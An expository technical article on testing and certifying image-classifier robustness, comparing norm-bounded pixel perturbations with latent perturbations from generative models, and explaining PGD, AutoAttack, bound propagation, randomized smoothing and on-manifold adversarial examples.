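# On-manifold and norm-bounded perturbations in testing and certifying classifier robustness

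## Classifiers, perturbations, certificates and generative models

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which compute a score for every label and return the label with the highest score. Such a network can label ordinary photographs accurately and still return a different label when someone alters a photograph in a way that no person would think relevant. Here, a classifier is robust if it returns the same label after such alterations. Whether it is robust therefore depends on which alterations count. Most researchers allow any sufficiently small change to the pixels. Others allow only the changes that can be made by a generative model, a network that has learned to produce images of the same kind.

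A scan of a handwritten 8 might be 28 pixels by 28, with each pixel a number from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One way to change it is to add a small number to each of the 784 pixels, with the numbers chosen to mislead the classifier. The result looks like the same 8 under faint static. Another way is to use a generative model, which represents the scan as a short list of numbers called a latent code. Changing the code slightly and having the model redraw the image adds no static, but the 8 may lose its tail or gain a bolder stroke. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) applies both kinds of change to images of digits, letters, clothes and faces and compares the results.

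In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) found latent codes for a picture of a head and its mirror image, then moved in a straight line from one code to the other. The generative model produced images of the head at the angles in between, and they examined whether a baldness classifier gave the same output for all of these images. Averaging the original two pictures pixel by pixel instead gives a meaningless overlay of two heads.

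### Budgets and adversaries

The perturbation set of an input x is the set of changed versions of x on which the classifier should keep its answer. *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) informally describes it as the set of examples that count as equivalent to x. Researchers usually define the set with a norm, which measures the size of a change, and a budget ε, which is the largest size allowed. The two norms that matter most here are L-infinity and L2. The L-infinity norm is the largest change in any single pixel. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. For an image with only two pixels, the L-infinity set would be a square around x and the L2 set would be a disc.

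A change can be small in one of these norms and large in another. An L-infinity budget of 0.3 allows every pixel in the image of the 8 to change by 0.3 at once, an L2 distance of 0.3 × 28 = 8.4. If the tail of the 8 consists of ten white pixels, erasing it gives an L2 distance of only about 3.2 but an L-infinity distance of 1, far over the budget.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has designed to make a system err. For a norm-bounded set, it is a misclassified input within the budget. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that this assumes small changes do not alter the true class, so a changed answer must be wrong. They also ask that every claim of robustness come with a threat model, which states what the adversary wants, knows and may do, because without one no experiment could contradict the claim. The perturbation set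 defines what the adversary may do. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes white-box attackers, who know the whole system, from black-box attackers, who can at most send inputs and read the answers. Researchers mostly test against white-box attackers, since a classifier that withstands them also withstands black-box attackers. Worst-case tests apply even when there is no actual adversary, because they also cover unforeseen accidents.

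### Sampling, attacking and certifying

The way to test a classifier on a perturbation set that takes the least computation is to draw members at random and count the errors. This estimates the classifier's average failure rate but is very little help in determining whether it can fail. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, and a 95% chance would require about three billion.

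An attack searches for the worst member of the set, usually by following the classifier's gradients (the directions in which its error grows fastest). If one attack succeeds, the classifier is not robust at x. A certificate is instead a proof, or a statistical guarantee with a stated confidence, that the prediction is constant over the whole set. When the set is a ball, the certified radius is the radius of the largest ball that the certificate covers.

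*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, puts attacks and certificates on one scale. The margin at a point is the score of the right label minus the highest score of any wrong one, and m is the smallest margin anywhere in the perturbation set of an input x. The classifier is robust at x exactly when m is positive. An attack measures the margin at the points it visits, so every value it finds is at least m. A verifier (a program that produces certificates) computes a number that is at most m. If the attack finds a negative margin, the classifier is not robust at x, and if the verifier's number is positive, the classifier is robust there. Often neither happens. If an attack breaks 400 of 1,000 images and a verifier certifies 450, the classifier is robust on between 450 and 600 of them, and the status of the other 150 is unknown.

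A failed attack is not even a weak certificate, as Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) showed directly in *SoundnessBench*. They trained 26 small networks to give the wrong answer at chosen points and to resist attack everywhere else. Then they ran projected gradient descent, the standard attack, from 1,000 starting points with 5,000 steps each, followed by AutoAttack, a bundle of several strong attacks. The attacks missed 206 of the planted errors. The inputs had between 10 and 75 numbers, far fewer than the scan of the 8, so input size doesn't explain the misses. In the two networks they examined more closely, the regions of error were tiny, with the planted points lying on average less than 0.001 from inputs that the network classified correctly.

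These networks were designed to be deceptive, and the count leaves out every planted error that an attack did find, so it doesn't show how common such pockets are in ordinary networks. The history of defences is better evidence of that. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) attacked several recent defences with gradient-free search methods and reduced their accuracy to nearly zero. NIST lists similar episodes since then, including a single study that bypassed 13 defences. Such defences often fail because they spoil the gradients an attack relies on without removing the errors.

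### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if every property it certifies is true, and complete if it certifies every property that is true. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) note in *No Soundness in the Real World* that an attack can be used as a verifier that reports "robust" whenever the attack finds no adversarial example. This verifier is complete, because the attack can't find adversarial examples where none exist. It isn't sound, because the attack can miss ones that do exist, and soundness is the property that matters for safety.

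Sound and complete verification is an NP-complete problem for networks built from the common ReLU unit (which passes positive numbers through and sets negative ones to zero), so no known method solves every case in reasonable time as networks grow. Most practical verifiers therefore give up completeness. They compute a lower bound on m, and a "no" may mean only that the bound was too loose. Some give a probabilistic guarantee instead. Li and colleagues use a guarantee that, where the classifier is not robust, there is at least a 99.9% probability that the method will not certify it.

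A verifier can be sound in theory and still have bugs in its software. Zhou and colleagues used their planted errors to test well-known verifiers and found that three of them certified false properties. On one network with average-pooling layers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each certified, in one of their modes, all nine inputs that had a planted error. Both relied on a library that wrongly treated two settings of such a layer as equal; its developers have since fixed the mistake. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the field's annual contest now includes a benchmark of this kind, in which every property is false, so an answer of "verified" probably means a bug.

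Szász and colleagues point out that even a bug-free verifier can be wrong about a deployed network. Verifiers model the network in exact real arithmetic, while the deployed network uses rounded arithmetic, where the order of operations can change the result. In double precision with downward rounding, for example, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. They built networks that detect such differences and misbehave only in a particular computing environment, and every verifier they tested missed the misbehavior. Nearly all certificates in the literature are for the network in exact arithmetic.

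### The data manifold

Changing an image through a generative model makes sense because real images occupy very little of the space of possible images. This idea is usually called the manifold hypothesis. Its simplest form, as Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024) state it in *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, is that data with D coordinates often lie on an unknown smooth surface, the manifold, with fewer than D dimensions.

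*EMNIST* (2017), a collection of handwritten characters, adds an empty border around each character so that it does not touch the edge of the image. The outermost pixels are therefore black in scan after scan. The outermost ring of a 28 by 28 image has 108 pixels, and a typical norm-bounded perturbation makes many of them slightly grey. The classifier was not trained on such images. Stutz and colleagues conclude that an image with an altered constant pixel has probability zero under the data distribution. A black border is the simplest kind of manifold, since it only fixes the values of some coordinates. The manifold hypothesis also claims that the remaining pixels depend on one another because of the way pens make strokes.

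Two informal observations support the broader claim. Filling an image with random pixel values will in practice never produce a natural image, no matter how many times you try. But you can always deform a natural image slightly and still have a natural image. The dimension of the manifold is roughly the number of independent ways in which the images vary. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) gives some figures for this dimension.

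*A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* gives 8 to 11 as the accepted range for the intrinsic dimension of 6,742 scans of the digit 1, each with 784 pixels. Estimates from eight methods ranged from about 8 to about 85. For photographs of a sculpted face, they ranged from 3.5 to nearly 26, although the dimension should be 3 because only the camera position and the light varied. The intrinsic dimension is therefore much smaller than the number of pixels, but its exact value is not known.

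The word "manifold" describes data only loosely, as *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) warns. Data may lie near a surface rather than exactly on it, or on several separate surfaces. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) cites evidence from 2023 that common image collections look more like a union of disconnected manifolds, one for each class and with differing dimensions. A generative model that applies a continuous function to a connected latent space cannot produce a set of images with gaps in it, so a model that generates both 5s and 6s must also generate something in between.

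### Encoders, decoders and generative models

A decoder, or generator, is a learned function G that turns a latent code z into an image. An encoder finds a code for a given image. If a model has no encoder, inversion can find the code by a search that adjusts z until G(z) looks like the image. A latent perturbation is a change u to the code, which changes the image that G produces.

Three families of model supply most of the decoders:

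- A variational autoencoder (VAE) trains an encoder and a decoder together. The encoder gives a small cloud of codes for each image, and training rewards accurate reconstruction while keeping the clouds close to a simple distribution, usually a bell curve centred on zero.
- A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones. The basic design has no encoder, so working with a given photograph requires inversion.
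- A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. It generates by starting from pure noise and cleaning it up in many small steps, and in latent diffusion models those steps take place in the code space of an autoencoder.

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues argue that diffusion models and some GANs produce better samples than VAEs because they can fit a low-dimensional manifold properly. The results of a test that uses latent perturbations therefore depend partly on the choice of generative model. Stutz and colleagues used a VAE-GAN hybrid with ten-dimensional latent codes and acknowledge that its output sometimes left the true manifold; one of their altered letters is a visibly irregular "A".

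They also had to account for perturbations that change the correct label. If the code of a 5 is changed enough, the decoder may generate a 6, and a classifier that outputs "6" is then right. They therefore defined an on-manifold adversarial example as a changed image that the classifier gets wrong and whose original label is still the most probable one under the true distribution of the data. Because that distribution is unknown, in practice they trained a separate model for each class and assumed that whatever the "5" model generates is a 5.

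### The two perturbation sets

With z as the code of x, the two sets look much alike on paper:

{x + d : ||d|| ≤ ε}

{G(z + u) : ||u|| ≤ η}

The first set depends only on x, a norm and a budget. It surrounds x in every direction, including those that turn the border grey. The second set also depends on G, and it contains x only if G(z) reproduces x exactly, which rarely happens with learned models. With a ten-number code, the second set has at most ten dimensions, so it has no volume in the 784-dimensional space of images, and a guarantee over it does not cover nearly all of the first set. The meaning of its budget η depends on the scale of the latent space. Doubling that scale and adjusting G to match leaves the images unchanged but doubles the latent distances between them.

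Wong and Kolter accept that a learned set lacks the rigour of a norm ball, and they propose two checks against real pairs of an image and its altered version. The set should contain a close approximation of the altered image, and random draws from the set should be likely to produce real alterations. Neither check is part of a certificate. A sound verifier that runs on G and the classifier together proves something about the images G generates, but whether those images match the 8s that people write has to be tested empirically.

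That leaves open which of these sets makes the more realistic test of a classifier, and what has to be true of G and its latent space before a guarantee over the second set has any bearing on real inputs.

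## Norm-bounded perturbations and how they are found and certified

The norm ball {x + d : ||d|| ≤ ε} is far too large to search exhaustively. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Even an attacker who could only raise or lower each number by the full budget ε would have 2^3072 changed images to try.

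### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for the point in the ball where the classifier's loss is highest. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the right label, so it grows as that probability falls. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran the search on the L-infinity ball like this:

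1. Start from a random point in the ball around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Its sign at each number shows whether raising that number slightly would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every number by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result back into the ball: any number that is now more than ε from its original value returns to exactly ε away.
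5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then restart from a new random point. The attack succeeds if any run reaches a wrong label.

With Π for the projection and L for the loss, one pass through steps 2 to 4 is

x_new = Π(x_old + α · sign(∇L(x_old)))

For the L2 ball, the step follows the gradient instead of its signs, and the projection shrinks the whole change to length ε. The same loop works on latent codes.

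On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 and a step of 2, with pixel values from 0 to 255. A value that starts at 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128. If the gradient stays positive, a run that starts at the original image raises that value to 128 in four steps, and the projection then keeps it there.

The projection has to happen at every step of the attack, because the attack can then make up for what it loses at one pixel by changing others. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) limited the sum of all pixel changes (the L1 norm) and also capped the change to any single value at 16/255. Applying the cap only after the attack finished, by clipping the perturbation, fooled the classifier on 47% of the images, while enforcing it at every step fooled the classifier on 92%.

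More steps and more restarts make PGD stronger. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits that kept 93.2% accuracy against 40 steps from one starting point, but only 89.3% against 100 steps from 20 starting points. They also attacked each of five images from 100,000 starting points. The runs ended at many different places in the ball, but at nearly the same loss, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

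They also used PGD for defence. In adversarial training, one runs PGD on each batch of images and trains the network on the perturbed images, with the original labels. Most of the classifiers that do best against norm-bounded attacks today are trained with some version of this method.

The conjecture allows for isolated errors that gradients don't lead to, like the ones that Zhou and colleagues planted. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example that nobody planted. For a handwritten 8 and a perturbation budget of 0.1, PGD with 200 steps and ten restarts found no misclassified image, but an exhaustive search of the same ball found one that the network classified as a 2.

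### AutoAttack and what PGD still misses

Poorly chosen settings can make PGD much weaker. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blame the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. A fixed step may be so large that it jumps over the worst points or so small that it never reaches them. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of twice the perturbation budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent moves raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving, then continues from the best point so far.

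If a classifier gives the right label a probability extremely close to 1, the computed cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by a large constant is enough to cause this without changing its answers. Croce and Hein therefore added a second loss, which divides the gap between the right label's score and the best wrong score by another gap between scores, so that the constant cancels out. On one published CIFAR-10 defence, Auto-PGD left an accuracy of 79.67% with cross-entropy and 41.16% with the new loss.

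AutoAttack consists of Auto-PGD with each of these losses and two older attacks, one that looks for the smallest change that alters the label and one that searches at random without gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds, and none of them needs tuning for a particular defence. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic defences. All but one were less accurate under attack than their papers had reported, 13 of them by more than ten percentage points. One digit classifier's accuracy fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, though attacks designed for a specific defence may be stronger.

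A more recent criticism is that PGD with cross-entropy maximises the wrong objective. It lowers the probability of the right label, but the classifier's answer changes only when a single wrong label overtakes the right one. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two perturbed versions of one image under the same budget. In the version with the higher loss, the right label had fallen to 30%, but the attack failed because the other 70% was spread over nine wrong labels, none above about 20%. The attack succeeded in the other version because one wrong label had reached 57%, although the right label still had 35%.

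Liu and colleagues estimate that PGD fails in this way on 1.5% to 3% of images. Their attack first lowers the right label's probability and then concentrates the remaining probability on one wrong label. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, PGD succeeded on 56.55% of images, Auto-PGD on 57.28% and the new attack on 58.79%. On a network trained differently, the gap between PGD and the new attack was about six points. The new attack performs about as well as the AutoAttack bundle, and the two together do better than either alone. So accuracies measured with PGD alone are probably a few points too high, and those measured with AutoAttack are also a little too high.

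### Certifying with intervals

Bound propagation follows the whole ball through the network one layer at a time. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, computes a lower and upper limit for every neuron. For a layer that computes weighted sums, Gowal and colleagues describe each interval by its centre and radius. The centre passes through the layer like an ordinary input. The radius of each output is the sum of the input radii, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. A ReLU unit then sets any negative limit to zero.

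Take a network with two inputs, x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.4, and two hidden neurons:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

Suppose that the margin is h1 − h2 − 0.3. At the original input it is 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5.

With an L-infinity budget of 0.1, each input has a radius of 0.1, so each weighted sum has a radius of 0.2. This puts h1 between 0.8 and 1.2, and h2 between 0 and 0.4. The margin is therefore at least 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, which is positive, so the calculation certifies the network over the whole ball.

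With a budget of 0.2, h1 lies between 0.6 and 1.4 and h2 between 0 and 0.6, and the bound on the margin falls to −0.3. The method can no longer certify the network, even though the network is still robust, with a true smallest margin of 0.1 in this ball. The bound is too low because it combines the smallest h1, which needs x1 = 0.4, with the largest h2, which needs x1 = 0.8, and no single input can have both values. Intervals don't capture the fact that two neurons depend on the same input, and in a deep network the resulting error builds up from layer to layer.

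Tighter methods track some of these dependencies but take longer to run. Gowal and colleagues kept the crude bound, which takes about as much computation as running the network twice, and trained the network to suit it by including in the loss the worst scores that the intervals allow. The budget starts at zero and grows during training. In 2018, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, they reduced the share of test images that were misclassified or had no certificate from 78.22% to 67.96%, which left about 32% provably correct. For the final count they used a slower, complete verifier and treated any image it couldn't settle within its limits as a failure.

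### Certifying with random noise

Randomized smoothing avoids the inside of the network altogether. It turns any base classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify x, one makes many copies, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, runs f on all of them and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if f gives the winning label to a noisy copy with probability at least p, and p is above one half, then g keeps its answer at every point within an L2 distance of

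R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. It is 0 for p = 0.5 and about 2.33 for p = 0.99. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is R = 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58. Given a separate upper bound q on the runner-up's probability, the radius becomes (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which reduces to σΦ⁻¹(p) when q = 1 − p.

To prove this, Cohen and colleagues worked out which base classifier f would be worst for g. Suppose someone moves x by d, and we know only that f gives 99% of the noisy copies of x the winning label. The worst such f has a flat boundary perpendicular to d, with the winning label on the near side and another label beyond it. For 99% of the noisy copies to fall on the near side, the boundary must be 2.33 standard deviations from x, a distance of 0.58. If x moves by less than 0.58, it stays on the near side, so most of its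 noisy copies still get the winning label. At exactly 0.58, they split evenly. Any other f that meets the 99% condition gives the winning label to at least as many noisy copies of the moved point. Since f could have this flat boundary, no one can prove a larger radius from p alone.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it. It guesses the winning label from 100 noisy copies of the input, then counts how often f returns that label on 100,000 new copies. From this count it calculates a lower confidence limit that has at most a 0.1% chance of exceeding p. For example, if f returns the guessed label for 99,100 of the 100,000 copies, the limit is about 0.990, and the radius at σ = 0.25 is again 0.58. The procedure abstains if the limit is one half or less.

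The number of samples also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the lower limit on p is only 0.99993, so R can't exceed about 3.8σ, or 0.95 at σ = 0.25. A larger σ raises the cap, but the added noise obscures more of the image. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the smoothed classifier of Cohen and colleagues correctly classified 67% of unaltered images at σ = 0.25 and 44% at σ = 1. With the best σ for each radius, its certified accuracy was 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1 and 12% at radius 3.

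The guarantee belongs to g and not to f, which may have adversarial examples very close to x. And f has to work on very noisy images. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical L2 length of 0.25 × √3072 ≈ 13.9, some 24 times the radius of 0.58 that it certifies. Cohen and colleagues point out that at moderately high noise levels the noisy images have practically no overlap with natural ones, so they trained f on noisy images too. (Some later methods shape the noise to the data instead.)

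### What the ball contains

The usual L-infinity budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031, which is hard to notice at any single pixel. A change that uses the full budget on all 3,072 values has an L2 length of 8/255 × √3072 ≈ 1.74, so a smoothing certificate would need an L2 radius of at least 1.74 to cover the whole L-infinity ball. A radius of 0.58 covers only L-infinity changes up to 0.58/√3072 ≈ 0.0105, which is less than 3/255.

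Sliding the photograph one pixel to the right would not change the label a person gives it. But wherever a dark area meets a light one, the values along the edge change by the full difference in brightness. If a vertical edge with a contrast of 0.5 runs from top to bottom, 32 pixels change by 0.5 in each of three colours. This change has an L-infinity size of 0.5, sixteen times the budget, and an L2 size of 0.5 × √96 ≈ 4.9. Brightening the whole picture slightly, by 0.05 on the scale from 0 to 1, also takes it outside the L-infinity ball.

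Most points in the ball are x plus visual noise. The ball extends in 3,072 independent directions, but Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) estimate in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that the natural images in one CIFAR-10 class vary in only about 20. If that is roughly right, natural variants of x occupy a tiny fraction of the ball's volume.

### Current accuracies

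RobustBench, a public ranking that runs AutoAttack on every entry, is the standard reference for accuracy under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 of its models, published up to 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 classified 75.28% of images correctly under attack and 93.6% of unaltered images. By comparison, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was 44% accurate under AutoAttack in Croce and Hein's tests. On ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4/255, the best model reached 62.12% under attack and 78.80% without it.

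These models are less accurate than standard classifiers on unperturbed images. In Bunzel's comparison, the best standard CIFAR-10 classifier labelled 99.5% of images correctly, almost six percentage points more than the most robust model. On ImageNet, the ten most robust models trailed the best standard one by an average of 13 points. Some of that gap comes from differences in network design rather than from the defence.

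The best certified results are mostly for L2 balls. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the leading methods for L2, and cites a 2020 result that L-infinity certificates converted from L2 ones matched the best available. A Lipschitz network has a known limit K on how much it can stretch the distance between two inputs. For example, a two-class network might give a positive score for one class and a negative score for the other. If its score at x is 0.6 and K = 1, an L2 change smaller than 0.6 can't bring the score to zero, so the certified radius is 0.6/K = 0.6. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that such a certificate needs only one run of the network. It is also deterministic, unlike one from smoothing.

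It is difficult to keep K small without making the network too weak. A simple bound on K is the product of the limits for the separate layers, so ten layers that can each double a distance give a bound of 1,024. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build their layers mainly from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it, so the product stays at 1. Their networks have up to two billion parameters, while most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million. They report the best certified accuracy to date on CIFAR-10 and an improvement of up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 1.

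On ImageNet, an accuracy certified at L2 radius 1 is not comparable with an accuracy under attack at L-infinity 4/255, because the certificate falls far short of covering that L-infinity ball. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so changing each by 4/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of about 6.1. A certified L2 radius of 1 covers all L-infinity changes only up to 1/√150,528 ≈ 0.0026, which is less than one of the 255 brightness steps.

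### The case for the norm ball and the case against it

Norm-bounded tests are appealing largely because anyone can check whether a changed image belongs to the set, and a certificate can't fail because a generator produces bad images. Bunzel could compare 186 models from many laboratories because they had all been tested on the same few sets.

The ball is also a suitable model for an attacker who can edit the image file, because that attacker can set pixels to values a camera would never produce. A classifier that a small perturbation can fool offers no protection against this attacker. A certificate rules out every attack inside the ball, including those not yet invented. Small-norm robustness is therefore a reasonable minimum requirement for security.

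Robustness within the norm ball is only a minimum requirement, since a real attacker need not stay within the conventional budget of 8/255. Mądry and colleagues note that with an L-infinity budget above 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey, which no classifier could label correctly. Even much smaller budgets may allow changes that alter an image's correct label. Yet budgets small enough to avoid this problem exclude one-pixel shifts and slight increases in brightness, which a deployed classifier will encounter.

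A norm is also a poor measure of how visible a perturbation is. The same L1 budget allows large changes to a few pixels or slight changes across the whole image. Shirian and colleagues tested 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinary (not adversarially trained) classifier. Capping the change to any single pixel value at 32/255 or less preserved a median of 97% of the attacks' successes. The largest change to any value typically fell by about 80%, so two attacks with the same budget and nearly the same success rate can look quite different.

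The objection that the norm ball contains mostly noise is weaker if robustness to that noise goes along with something more useful, and Salvatore and colleagues have some evidence that it does. Starting from random noise, they adjusted images until a network assigned them to a class with at least 90% confidence. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the images classified as cats, for example, varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions and still looked like noise to a person. Across 18 networks, those with higher accuracy under norm-bounded attack assigned a narrower range of images to a class with this confidence. Even the most robust networks included far more images than people would, and the correlation doesn't show that norm-bounded robustness causes the narrowing.

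## Latent perturbations and how they are generated

Natural variants of a photograph take up almost none of its norm ball, so testing a classifier on them requires another way to describe them. Latent attacks use a decoder for this. They change a latent code, decode the result and check the classifier's prediction. Most search much as PGD does, but over latent codes instead of pixels.

### Checking that the label survives

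For an image x with label y and a classifier f, Stutz and colleagues call a changed image x̃ an on-manifold adversarial example if

f(x̃) ≠ y, and p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other label y′

Here p is the true distribution of the data. Suppose x is a 5 and the attack partly closes its lower loop. If 70% of all characters ever written that look exactly like the result were meant as 5s and 30% as 6s, then 5 is still the right answer, and a classifier that returns 6 is wrong. If the shares were 40% and 60%, the attack would have turned the 5 into a 6.

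The definition doesn't limit the size of the perturbation, so even a large change qualifies if the label stays the same. The requirement that the perturbed image lie on the manifold is implicit in p(y | x̃), which has a clear meaning only for images that the data distribution can produce.

Nobody can check the condition directly, because no such collection of characters exists and an image of 784 pixels hardly ever occurs twice. A network trained to estimate p(y | x̃) would be another classifier, and it might make the same errors as the one under test.

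Stutz and colleagues trained a separate encoder and decoder for each class. The decoder for 5s gives some reason to think that x̃ is plausible as a 5, but the definition requires 5 to be more probable than 6, and this decoder was trained only on 5s. Where carelessly written 5s and 6s look alike, it may generate an image that most people would read as a 6. Choosing the decoder also requires the correct label, so the method works only on labelled images.

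They built one dataset, FONTS, that avoids these problems. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, and a program shifts, shears, scales and rotates each letter by known amounts. The latent code consists of those amounts, the typeface and the letter. The decoder is therefore exact, and an attack that changes only the amounts can't change the letter.

### The attack step by step

With enc and dec for the encoder and decoder, L for the loss and ζ for the latent perturbation, the attack tries to solve

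maximise L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y) over ζ, subject to ||ζ||∞ ≤ η

It runs like this:

1. Encode the image with the encoder for its class: z = enc(x).
2. Pick a random starting perturbation ζ within the budget η.
3. Decode z + ζ and run the classifier on the resulting image. Stop if the label is wrong.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to ζ. The calculation runs backwards through the classifier and then through the decoder, and it shows how each latent number affects the loss.
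5. Change ζ in the direction that raises the loss.
6. Project: cut every entry of ζ back to the range from −η to η, and every entry of z + ζ back to the range the decoder was trained on.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 up to 40 times, then restart from a new random ζ, for five starts in all.

Stutz and colleagues set η = 0.3 and kept each of the ten latent numbers between −2 and 2. Training pushes the codes towards a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, so the attack can change each number by up to 0.3 standard deviations. The attack can move a whole code by at most 0.3 × √10 ≈ 0.95, whereas two codes drawn at random from that distribution are typically about 4.5 apart. The limit of ±2 keeps the search out of the tails, where the decoder has had little training.

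Stutz, Hein and Schiele used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.005. Adam typically moves each coordinate of ζ by no more than about the learning rate per step, so 40 steps cover roughly 0.2. A run that began at ζ = 0 would probably not reach the edge of the box, which makes the random starts important. According to *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, they drew the starting distance uniformly between zero and the budget. Drawing uniformly by volume would put most starts near the surface, since half the volume of a ten-dimensional ball lies in the outer 7% of its radius.

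The same budget, such as a move of 0.3, may allow a larger change to one handwritten digit than to another, because the decoders were trained with different weights on accurate reconstruction relative to the bell-curve shape of the codes. The weight was 2.5 for most digits, but 5.6 for the 1 and 2.25 for the 8.

### Random search around a code

An earlier attack needs neither gradients nor labels. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, trained a GAN and a separate network, the inverter, that finds a code for a given image. For an image x with code z, they looked for the nearest code whose decoded image the classifier puts in a different class from x. They drew 5,000 random codes close to z. If none of them changed the class, they widened the search by 0.01 and drew again. A faster version starts with a wide search and narrows it by repeated halving, which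 cut the time to about a quarter.

The method works on any classifier that returns an answer, even one without gradients, such as a random forest (a vote among decision trees). It sets no perturbation budget in advance and instead measures the distance to the nearest error it finds. Over 100 images of digits, this distance averaged 1.24 for a random forest with 90.45% accuracy and 1.61 for a neural network with 98.71% accuracy. These distances are only upper bounds, because the random draws may have missed a closer error.

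Zhao and colleagues assume that small latent changes preserve the class, but acknowledge that larger ones sometimes don't. In a pilot study with 20 digits and 13 responses to each question, people said that 88% of the images that fooled the forest looked handwritten, but only 71% of those that fooled the network. The assumption is weaker still for their photographs of churches and towers. To change the classifier's answer from "church" to "tower", the search sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings and in some cases turned a tree into a tower. It's hard to say that the classifier made a mistake if the picture now contains a tower.

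They also applied the search to sentences, which have no equivalent of faint pixel noise. One classifier correctly labeled "The man is walking his dog" as contradicting a sentence about a man grilling, but the label changed when the search replaced it with "The man is walking by the dog".

### Search from scratch within a class

An attacker may have no particular image to disguise. Someone who can manufacture a new stop sign needs only a sign that people recognise and the classifier doesn't. Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, therefore started from a random code z⁰ and a chosen class. Their GAN takes the class as an extra input, so g(z, y) is meant to be an image of class y. They minimised a loss with three parts:

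- The first is low when the target classifier f gives the wrong label.
- The second penalises any latent number that moves more than a small distance from its value in z⁰.
- The third is low when an auxiliary classifier, trained along with the GAN, still recognises class y.

The second part mainly adds variety, because without it the search might produce the same image every time. The third is meant to preserve the label, but *AT-GAN* (2019) points out that an image can receive the intended label from the auxiliary classifier and still look unrealistic to a person. In their experiments on handwritten digits, Song and colleagues set the third part's weight to zero, so the label depended on the generator alone.

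Five online workers checked the label of each image by choosing a digit or "N/A", and the majority decided. On real digits, the majority vote matched the true label 99.6% of the time.

Song and colleagues attacked two classifiers certified for an L-infinity budget of 0.1. The certificates guaranteed that no attack within that budget could succeed on more than 5.8% of images for the first classifier and 35.0% for the second. Song and colleagues report success rates of 88.8% and 86.6%, respectively. These results are consistent with the certificates, which cover balls around particular images in the dataset, because the generated digits lie outside those balls.

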